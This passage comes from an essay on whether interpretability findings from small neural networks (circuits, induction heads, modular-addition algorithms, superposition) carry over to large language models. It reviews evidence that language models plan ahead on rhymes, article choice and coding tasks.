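The correlations are less impressive than they look because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The similar timing of the rises is better evidence. Trott measured only where the heads attended, and acknowledges that showing what the heads do would require a causal intervention.

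In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did intervene, studying circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, a model reads that John and Mary went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it should predict "Mary". Some attention heads detect that John's name has occurred twice. Others use this to direct a third group, called name movers, away from John, and this third group copies "Mary" into the answer.

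Individual heads came and went. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. In a circuit for another task, one head lost its role late in training just as a different head took it over. To test whether the algorithm survived such changes, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues removed the heads responsible for each step and computed

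share explained = effect of removing those heads / effect of removing everything that could feed the same step.

The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that produce the answer. They stayed fairly stable through training and were also high in the larger models. The algorithm therefore persisted even when the parts that carried it out changed.

However, the 160-million-parameter model did not use one type of head that the larger models used to detect the repeated name. Heads that lower the probability of repeated words also had opposite effects in different models. They improved performance in the Pythia models but worsened it in the circuit that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 small.

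Tigges, Hanna and colleagues chose tasks that even small models could learn, and all their models shared a design and training data. They warn that more complex tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. Planning over many steps is one such task, so the consistency they found across model sizes supports premise 4 less than it might seem to.

### Induction heads

The clearest success is the pair of attention heads that lets a language model continue "A B C A B" with C. The second is called an induction head. Researchers at Anthropic described this circuit in 2021 in transformers with only two layers, and reported in 2022 that induction heads also form in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found that they emerge in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens of training.

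Induction heads match across models in function, development and relation to other parts, and they tend to occupy similar relative positions. Trott knows of no study that has compared their configuration. Researchers proposed in 2022 that induction heads are a major source of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt, but their causal evidence came mainly from small models. Researchers still disagree about how much large models depend on induction heads for this ability. Some of these heads also seem to match kinds of things instead of exact repeats, which no one would have predicted from the two-layer example.

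Trott suggests that induction heads carry over so well because text often repeats itself, so any model that has to predict the next token benefits from looking up what followed the same token earlier. The two-layer models and the large ones also shared a basic architecture and were trained on similar text with the same objective. The Sokoban network shares none of these with a language model. Both might benefit from planning, but that doesn't guarantee they will develop the same mechanism for it.

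### Modular addition

Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer had learned to do it by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks on the same task and found that they did not reliably learn this method.

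On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock method, which Nanda and colleagues found, adds the angles to get 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, or 1 o'clock. Other networks used the Pizza method, which averages the positions of the two points. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is inside the circle at 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30°, again 1 o'clock.

The Pizza method breaks down when the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 4, although the sums are 12 and 2. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle, the two methods score each possible answer c as follows:

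Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest for the right answer, but the extra factor in the Pizza score is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite. The networks make up for this by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. A Pizza network that added numbers modulo 59 was only 32.8 per cent accurate when the researchers left it one circle, and 91.4 per cent accurate when they left it three.

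Complete networks of both kinds answered every question correctly, so accuracy could not show which method a network used. The strength of a network's attention largely determined which method it learned. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that Clock must multiply parts of the two inputs' representations, which attention makes possible, whereas Pizza begins by adding them. When Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced learned attention with fixed, uniform attention, the networks switched from Clock to Pizza. The switching point also depended on the network's width, and some networks seemed to use a mixture of the two.

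Many networks fitted neither description. By the study's strict standard, only 34.31 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and about 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but it may seem robust partly because of which networks researchers chose to analyse.

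McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single algorithm. The algorithm resembles finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other number below 91 is on both lists.

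In the networks, each group of neurons responds to a set of answers that are close together on one of the circles. The sets for different circles overlap at the right answer. Because the sets only need to be approximate, this works even for a prime number such as 59, which has no factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues found the pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention, with one to four layers. They compare these networks to programs that run the same search algorithm but store their data differently.

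Two networks can therefore share a mechanism at one level of description and differ at a lower one. Which level matters depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Predicting that a network will be least confident about nearly opposite numbers requires knowing that it uses the Pizza algorithm. Similarly, a large model might share the Sokoban network's abstract algorithm, extending a plan from both ends until the parts meet. But it might not take whichever route connects first, because that behavior comes from the Sokoban network's particular kernels.

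The research on small networks gave researchers something to look for in larger language models. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) examined GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion). When these models added numbers, a few repeating wave patterns accounted for most of what the later layers contributed. The study suggests that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 work similarly, but the only evidence is that they made similar errors, because the researchers couldn't examine their internals.

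*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized language models add with the Clock algorithm. The models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line. The small networks also use circles, but not the line. Ordinary addition needs something like the line because a position on a circle that repeats every ten can't distinguish 3 from 13. Nobody could have deduced from the small networks alone that these models would use Clock instead of Pizza.

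Knowing which mechanism to look for also makes it easier to mistakenly find it in a network that doesn't use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For addition, this means comparing Clock with Pizza and with methods that use no circles, and checking that the same analysis finds no addition algorithm in an untrained model.

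### Superposition

In the cases so far, a small network suggested what a larger one might be doing. The idea of superposition also shaped the tools researchers used to examine networks. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed explanation is that a network has to represent more features, or separate properties of its input, than it has neurons. In superposition, it represents each feature with its own combination of neurons, and the combinations overlap as little as possible.

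Two neurons can hold three features this way. Write each feature as a pair of activations:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Reading a feature means multiplying its pair of numbers by the current activations, adding the two products, and treating negative results as zero. If only A is present, A reads 1 while B and C read −0.5, which counts as zero. If B and C are present together, the activations are (−1, 0), and each reads only 0.5. The scheme works well if features rarely occur together, which is why the theory requires them to be sparse.

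The evidence that training can produce superposition came from toy models. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one that had to remember 400 features with 30 neurons. Anthropic researchers say on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that they showed superposition can arise naturally in training when the useful features are sparse. These results show that superposition is possible, but not that it explains the neurons of large models. Finding polysemantic neurons isn't enough to establish that, because they can have other causes. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three, including features that don't overlap at all but don't line up with single neurons.

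In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that superposition was the wrong explanation. Much of the early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, where almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports retraining the network with ordinary improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, after which between 99 and 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things.

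If this is right, researchers had treated the quirks of one network as facts about networks in general. Cammarata also reports preliminary audits of a language model, Qwen3-32B. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90 per cent had one main job and about 7 per cent had two related ones. Many of the odd combinations seemed to have developed step by step. For example, one neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still be included, and on what counts as a single job.

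Other work partly supports this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate superposed features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) studied one Qwen model in more detail. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of its expert neurons' activations raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, though some were polysemantic.

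Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme also supports part of the claim. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output, as well as what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron fired on inputs that look unrelated, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, but it added the name "John" for both. They also found that changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, so readable neurons don't imply that each fact has its own neuron.

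The critics mostly question how far the new results generalize. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied a similar sparsity test to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron is readable, tracing a computation through that many is hard. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire results are based on and whether those results hold for gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

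Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that both sides may be partly right about different parts of the network. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, the running record that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, because many features have to share limited space there. Linsefors thinks the interference would cause too much noise in the neurons, which do much of the computing.

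The toy models still show that superposition can happen, and it may well occur in the residual stream of large models. But it now seems a much weaker explanation of why large models' neurons look confusing than it did when researchers built their tools around it. That explanation relies on the doubtful assumption that large models have the same shortage of neurons as the toy models and handle it in the same way.

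### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers learned what carried over in each of these cases by examining the larger models, which raises an old objection to animal experiments. A toxicologist who tests a chemical on rats to learn what it does to people can rely on the results only if she knows that the chemical works similarly in both. But if she already knows how it works in people, she doesn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

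Steel replies that researchers don't have to compare the whole mechanism. They can work it out in the animal, then compare it with the human one only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. His example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but very little in mice. The liver converts aflatoxin into a reactive compound, which can damage DNA unless the body neutralises it first. Mice neutralise it much more effectively than rats do. Researchers can therefore choose which animal is the better guide to people by comparing how well people neutralise the compound, without knowing everything about how aflatoxin causes cancer in people. In this respect, people are more like rats.

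If every earlier difference that matters would have to show up at a later stage of a mechanism, researchers only need to compare that later stage. For example, the amount of DNA damage from aflatoxin reflects both how much of the reactive compound the liver makes and how much it neutralises, so researchers can compare the damage instead of comparing each process separately.

This works in biology because toxicologists know roughly where species are likely to differ. Rats and people inherited most of their biochemistry from common ancestors, and studies of other mammals show which parts tend to vary. Neural networks have no common ancestors, but shared architecture, training data and starting weights can also give us reason to expect similar mechanisms. Two Pythia models share an architecture and training data, so we can reasonably assume a simple circuit is alike in both until a comparison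 at some stage shows otherwise.

The Sokoban network and a language model differ at nearly every stage, from the form of their input to how each could store and extend a plan. Comparing them at every stage would mean working out how the language model plans, with no help from the Sokoban results.

Steel's shortcut is more promising. However the earlier stages work, a stored plan matters only if it influences what the model does now. Researchers can therefore test whether changing a language model's representation of a later action changes its present action. Research on planning features does this with words that a model has not yet written. If the present action changes as predicted, the evidence for planning comes from the language model itself, and the Sokoban network is only the source of the hypothesis.

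Large models may also resemble each other more than they resemble small ones. Trott mentions the hypothesis that models converge on similar representations as they grow and train on more data. In the Pythia study, two models of different sizes developed their previous-token heads more similarly when both were larger. If the pattern holds for planning, a finding from one frontier model would be a better guide to another frontier model than any finding from a small network.

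### Small models as a place to develop methods

Small networks can also help researchers develop methods for studying large ones, and a method can work on large networks even if they lack the mechanism it first revealed. Zhong and colleagues used their fully analysed networks to build measures that automatically classify other networks as Clock or Pizza. They could then train many more networks and see how the algorithm changed with attention and width. Training a frontier model hundreds of times for that purpose would be too expensive for anyone.

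Anthropic researchers first used a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model. In a later article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, they asked whether such methods would work for large models, or whether practical obstacles or deeper differences would prevent it. They then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model of its time, and extracted interpretable features. This didn't prove that the model's neurons were in superposition, since an autoencoder may find interpretable features in activations that were already interpretable. If Cammarata is right, researchers spent years improving a tool for a problem that the neurons of large models mostly don't have.

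Better software could eventually find the circuits in any new model quickly, so nobody would have to infer them from a small network. Trott considers this objection and replies that researchers would still need a theory to describe how the circuits in different models resemble each other. For a safety decision about one particular model, though, examining that model directly would be more useful than the theory, if the software were reliable.

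Small networks are well suited to testing tools meant to identify a network's goal. Researchers could train the two Sokoban networks imagined earlier, one that pushes boxes to targets and one that pushes them to anything red, and run such a tool on both. They could also run it on an untrained network, which has no goal to find. A tool that failed on these three would be a poor choice for a large model, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

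## Planning ahead inside language models

To test premise 4 for planning, researchers must find out whether a language model represents something it will write later, and whether that representation affects what it writes now. Since 2025, several teams have tested this with rhymes and with the choice between "a" and "an". Others have looked for signs of it in reasoning models and coding agents.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

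In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests that it didn't wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

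The researchers then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the ending changed too, from a simile that suited "rabbit" to a direct statement that suited "habit". When the researchers inserted a feature for "green" from another poem, the model wrote a line that led up to "green", although the word didn't rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time.

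These results are striking, but Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that they consist of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce them. The Anthropic researchers also found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. Their tools may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan.

A much smaller model responded differently to the same prompt. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Suppressing its features for "habit" did not change the words leading up to the rhyme. The model seems to have improvised, combining cues from the sound and the subject only when it reached the last word.

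Some evidence also comes from a more capable model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that turns activations into readable sentences. According to Anthropic's shorter account of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, these sentences show Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit" before it gets there. However, this is a form of decoding, and decoding a future word is not enough to establish that a model plans.

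### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why with a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later numbers, but the model has no need to plan them. They therefore define planning by what a representation causes. Suppose a model has read n tokens. Forward planning requires an internal representation that causes the model to write a particular word or concept at

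position n + k, where k > 1.

Backward planning requires the model's representation of a planned word to also cause it to write earlier words that make the planned word fit. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a representation of "Austin" may already be active when the model reads "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so this is probably not backward planning.

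Backward planning matters more for the comparison with Sokoban. A network that represented a box's final position but chose its pushes without using that information would not be planning a route. In the carrot couplet, the evidence for backward planning is that the simile disappeared when the researchers suppressed "rabbit".

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their main task, the model reads that someone who studies living organisms is a biologist, then has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because the word after it will be "accountant".

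To trace how a model chooses the article, they used transcoders. These are auxiliary networks that learn to reproduce the output of part of a layer using features that are easier to interpret, only a few of which are active at once. In the largest model, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The description of the job activates features for accountants.
2. These activate features that make the model more likely to write "accountant".
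3. Those features activate others that favour "an".
4. The model writes "an", and then "accountant".

Only the 14-billion-parameter model was reliable, choosing "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models always chose "a", the more common article, and the other two fell in between. Not knowing the coming word doesn't fully explain the smaller models' failures. In a similar task about dogs leaving a group, they could work out that one dog remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

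Hanna and Ameisen then intervened on the features for the planned word. In cases a model had got right, setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. In cases it had got wrong, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Cases that called for "a" hardly changed, probably because a model can get those right by default.

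A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" features promote "an" directly because "an" often appears near "accountant". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the features again while holding all the model's other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan the verb in "there is 1 dog left", which is much less likely to be a stored phrase.

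This is good causal evidence of both kinds of planning, but over the shortest distance the definition allows. The planned word is two tokens away, and the model has to adjust only one word to fit it.

### Rhymes in open models

Couplets require a longer plan, and Hanna and Ameisen found much less backward planning in them. The larger models did show forward planning. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a different one, and these models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. Without any intervention, the largest model produced a correct rhyme about 60 per cent of the time.

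To test for backward planning, they took the second lines the model had written with and without the intervention and removed the last word of each. They then had the model complete both versions while steering it towards the new rhyme by altering its activations. The altered line was no easier to complete with the new rhyme than the original, though it should have been if the model had built the line around that rhyme.

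The models' circuits suggest why. The rhyme has little influence on most of the second line. Near the end, features that detect that the line is about to end make the model attend to the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match. There were exceptions in a small minority of couplets, such as a feature for "night" that became active early enough to produce the whole phrase "in the night".

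Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also used steering, but without transcoders. For each pair of rhymes they calculated

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

from 85 first lines for each rhyme, and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. In one example, the first line ended in "wing" and Gemma2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly.

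To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. Someone who reads only "Soaring above bathed in a golden" can guess "light" without knowing that the line has to rhyme. In every model, the replacement word had the intended rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering did about as well as ordinary ones.

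They also asked questions with one-noun answers and steered the models at the question mark. In all 23 models, steering towards a noun that begins with a consonant produced more answers with "a" and fewer with "an". In a smaller experiment with a harder question-answering task, Gemma3 27B also showed signs of planning several tokens ahead.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where a model stores an upcoming rhyme. They trained probes on models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyming word much better than a probe one token later. The gap grew with scale. In the Gemma-3 family, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

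When Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly, switching to the new rhyme 63 per cent of the time at the best layer. No other model switched more than 7 per cent of the time, even when they replaced the activations in every layer at the line break. Most of the other models did switch when the activations were replaced at the rhyming word of the first line. These models were evidently using information from that word, and the information that the probes had found at the line break had almost no effect.

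In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carried most of the information from the rhyming word to the line break. Replacing only the output of these heads produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of the full effect. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

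### Why the results differ

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different tests for planning. Hanna and Ameisen say that simple planning needs about 14 billion parameters, the size at which a Qwen-3 model reliably chooses the right article. Maar and colleagues say that planning starts at 1 billion because steering changes how often a model of that size uses each article or rhyme. Steering can work on models much too small to be reliable, and Hanna and Ameisen themselves found working features in models that usually failed.

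The tests for backward planning also set different standards. Maar and colleagues require only that a line lead to its rhyme more often than chance, so a model may pass by preparing just the last two or three words. Hanna and Ameisen require the altered line to suit the new rhyme better than the original line does. They also kept steering while the model chose the last word. The steering worked less than half the time, which may have hidden a small difference between the lines.

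Both sets of results fit a model that improvises most of the line and prepares the last few words. Maar and colleagues found something like this in Gemma2 9B. Two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four couplets, and they usually affected the next word only towards the end of the line. Repeating the test after deleting more of the second line would help show how early the words begin to favour the rhyme.

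Where the researchers intervened matters even more. Steering at the rhyming word worked in all the models that Maar and colleagues tested, typically in the lower layers. Changing a word's activations that early is much like changing the word itself, so a model that stored no plan and looked back for a rhyme only when it needed one would also switch to the new rhyme.

An effect at the line break is better evidence of a stored plan, because the model must have moved the information there. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui, who didn't test Gemma2 9B, agree with this result, as they found the effect only in Gemma3 27B. Claude 3.5 Haiku also showed the effect, but Llama-3.1-70B did not, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model stores the rhyme this way.

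A model that doesn't store a plan at the line break might still plan. It could attend to the first line's rhyming word throughout the second line, so that the rhyme influences every word it writes. Ma and Rui show that most models don't keep a usable plan at the line break, but they don't test whether the second line's rhyme affects the earlier words in that line.

### Reasoning models and coding agents

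Rhymes and articles are far from the work people give AI agents. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) looked for planning in two medium-sized open models fixing real software. They collected 22,714 runs, with a median length of 52 steps, and trained probes to predict whether the program would pass its tests some number of steps later.

They scored the probes by AUC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen passing case above a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5. For one of the models, Laguna-XS.2, the results were approximately:

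| Steps ahead | AUC on SWE-Bench-Verified | AUC on SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents anticipate programs they have not yet written, up to roughly 25 steps ahead. But a probe could achieve these scores by detecting that a task is easy. An agent that finds a bug simple is more likely to have a working program 25 steps later, whether or not it has planned a particular edit. The 25-step figure may also overstate how far ahead the agents anticipate, because a program's label stays the same until the next edit and the median run contained only two edits. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the agents use the information, and they suggest changing the activations along a probe's direction and checking whether the agents' edits change.

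Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found a much shorter planning horizon in models that reason in writing. In one of their 12 tasks, a model had to count how often a digit appeared in a sequence and report whether the count was odd or even. A probe on a model they had trained for such tasks was right 51 per cent of the time just before the last digit was counted, and 97 per cent of the time just after. The general-purpose model Qwen3-32B gave similar results.

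This shows that the models don't work out the answer in advance, but planning a calculation doesn't require knowing its result. Someone adding up a long bill can know every step to take without knowing the total. Two other tests by Xu and colleagues give better evidence about whether the models plan their steps. The probes' top five predictions usually included the right token only up to two tokens ahead, except in tasks where the reasoning followed a regular pattern. On most tasks, the probes also couldn't reliably predict how long the reasoning would be.

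A model may make a single decision before it writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two small reasoning models would call an external tool, such as a function that sets a speaker's volume. A probe could predict the decision before the reasoning began, with an AUC above 0.9. At the highest strengths, steering along the corresponding direction reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and whether the steering pushed towards or away from a tool call. Steering along an unrelated direction reversed none.

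Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model reasoned, so their causal evidence shows that the direction affects the decision, but not that the signal present at the start determines it. Choosing whether to call a tool also doesn't require planning a sequence of steps.

*Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) reports another kind of intervention, skipping a layer to measure how much the model's later predictions change. In later turns of a coding task, those predictions depended on more layers and on deeper ones. The agent may be doing more processing as the task goes on, but the result doesn't show whether that processing represents future actions.

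The closest language-model counterpart to Sokoban is still the maze agent that Arghal and colleagues studied. They could decode parts of its route but could not redirect the agent by changing a single layer. So in the experiments covered here, researchers have not yet both decoded a planned sequence of actions in a multi-step language-model agent and changed that sequence by editing its internal representation.

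### Comparison with the Sokoban network

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist of the findings about planning in game-playing networks. It covers representations of consequences several steps ahead, plans that improve with more computation, revision of poor routes, extension from both ends, and several partial plans at once. Language models match some parts of this description and not others:

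| | Sokoban network | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| End state | Backward paths start at the targets | Interventions reveal a planned word or rhyme in several models |
| Influence on earlier steps | Editing a path reroutes the player or a box | Clear for an article just before the planned word; for most of a line, only in examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Alternatives | Rival paths coexist and suppress each other | Rival words coexist, but nobody has found how the model chooses |
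| Effects of moves | Kernels encode where a push leaves a box | No comparable finding |
| Distance | Up to about 50 moves, including the route | About eight tokens to a rhyme, but only the end |

The end state is the closest match. In both cases, researchers can change what the system eventually does by changing a representation of something that lies ahead. The planned word is less like a goal than a Sokoban target is, though, and closer to a planned push, because the model selects it on the way to satisfying a request for a poem.

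The two mechanisms are less alike than the word "backward" implies. The Sokoban network works back from the target one square at a time, so each planned push depends on the one after it. In the language models, a planned word affects an earlier word, but nobody has shown a chain in which each word determines the one before it, starting from the last.

Researchers could use adjectives to test for such a chain. For example, they could take a model that is about to write "a boiled egg" and replace its planned noun with "banana" in a context that calls for "an unripe banana". If the noun affected the article only directly, the change would favour "a", because "banana" begins with a consonant. A model that worked back from the noun through the adjective would switch to "an" to match "unripe".

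**Alternatives.** Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, and used the second when researchers suppressed the first. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found more general signs of this. They compressed a model's activations into a small set of codes and measured the mutual information between them,

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))],

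which is zero if knowing one code tells you nothing about the other. The models kept information about correct continuations that they did not go on to write. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues warn against reading mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they did not change the activations to find out whether the models use this information. There is no counterpart yet to the experiment that switched off the competition between two Sokoban routes and left both active.

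The Sokoban network has to represent the effects of its moves, whereas a model that writes "an" before "accountant" only has to encode which words go together. An agent that edits software would need to represent what an edit will do to the program. The best evidence so far that agents do this comes from probes, which may instead be detecting whether a task is easy.

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the line break. The experiments found that the model represented this word in advance, but did not find the same for the tokens in between. An eight-move Sokoban plan includes every push along the way, so the two distances are not comparable.

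Premise 4 therefore holds for planning only in a limited sense. Some language models represent a later word before they write it, and changing the representation changes the word and sometimes the words leading up to it. These representations do part of what the path channels do. Researchers have not found the rest of the Sokoban mechanism in language models, which extends a route step by step, checks it against the effects of moves and drops routes that fail.

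Language models also don't seem to have a single planning mechanism. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry information about a rhyme contribute little when the same model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan task by task, starting with common tasks where planning most improves their predictions, so a model may plan ahead when choosing between "a" and "an" but not when writing a poem.

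### Small tasks and written plans

Writing a couplet or a sentence about an accountant is also a small task with a clear test for success. Researchers chose these tasks, as others chose Sokoban, because they knew in advance what a plan would look like. A finding about rhymes in a large model doesn't have to be generalized from one kind of network to another. But using it to explain how the same model manages a long programming job still requires premises 3 and 5.

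The models that companies deploy as agents may also plan more than these experiments suggest. Hanna and Ameisen note that ordinary training on text puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model then predicts "accountant" from the correct article. Developers now train many agents by reinforcement on their own output, where a model must continue from the words it has already produced, and this might reward planning. Maar and colleagues found that models given further training to follow instructions generally scored higher on their planning measures than the base versions. They suggest that this training may strengthen planning, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement from that of other kinds of training.

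A reasoning model can also write its plan down, which Maar and colleagues call an explicit plan, as opposed to an implicit one held in activations. Once a model has written that it will fix the parser and then run the tests, it can reread those words, so it has less need to carry the whole sequence internally. This may be why Xu and colleagues found such a short horizon. Similarly, when Arghal and colleagues decoded a maze from their agent's activations, the accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent after the agent had reasoned in writing.

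The Sokoban network can store a plan only in its internal state, so overwriting that state is enough to change the plan. A reasoning agent can also write its plan down, so researchers would have to edit the written plan and the activations, separately and together, to find out which one its later actions follow.

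## Whether laboratory tasks represent the world

Premise 5 is that a large model acts in situations that resemble the toy planning task in the respects the mechanism depends on. Psychologists argued for decades over the same premise about people. Much of the vocabulary of that argument comes from Egon Brunswik, who thought psychologists studied people and animals carefully but neglected the environments they act in.

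### A cue that works in only one place

Nobody can see another person's age directly, so people judge it from cues such as grey hair. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* uses this example to explain three correlations that Brunswik distinguished:

ecological validity = correlation between the cue and the person's age

cue utilization = correlation between the cue and the observer's judgment

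achievement = correlation between the observer's judgment and the person's age

In Brunswik's sense, ecological validity is a fact about a cue and its environment, so grey hair would predict age equally well even if no observer ever noticed it.

Suppose four people live in a village and four people of the same ages live in a city. In the city, the 30-year-old has dyed their hair silver and the 60-year-old has dyed theirs brown. Grey or silver hair counts as 1 and any other colour as 0.

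| Age | Hair in the village | Hair in the city |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 70 | 1 | 1 |

With h for hair and a for age, the ecological validity of the cue is

r = Σ(h − mean h)(a − mean a) / √[Σ(h − mean h)² × Σ(a − mean a)²].

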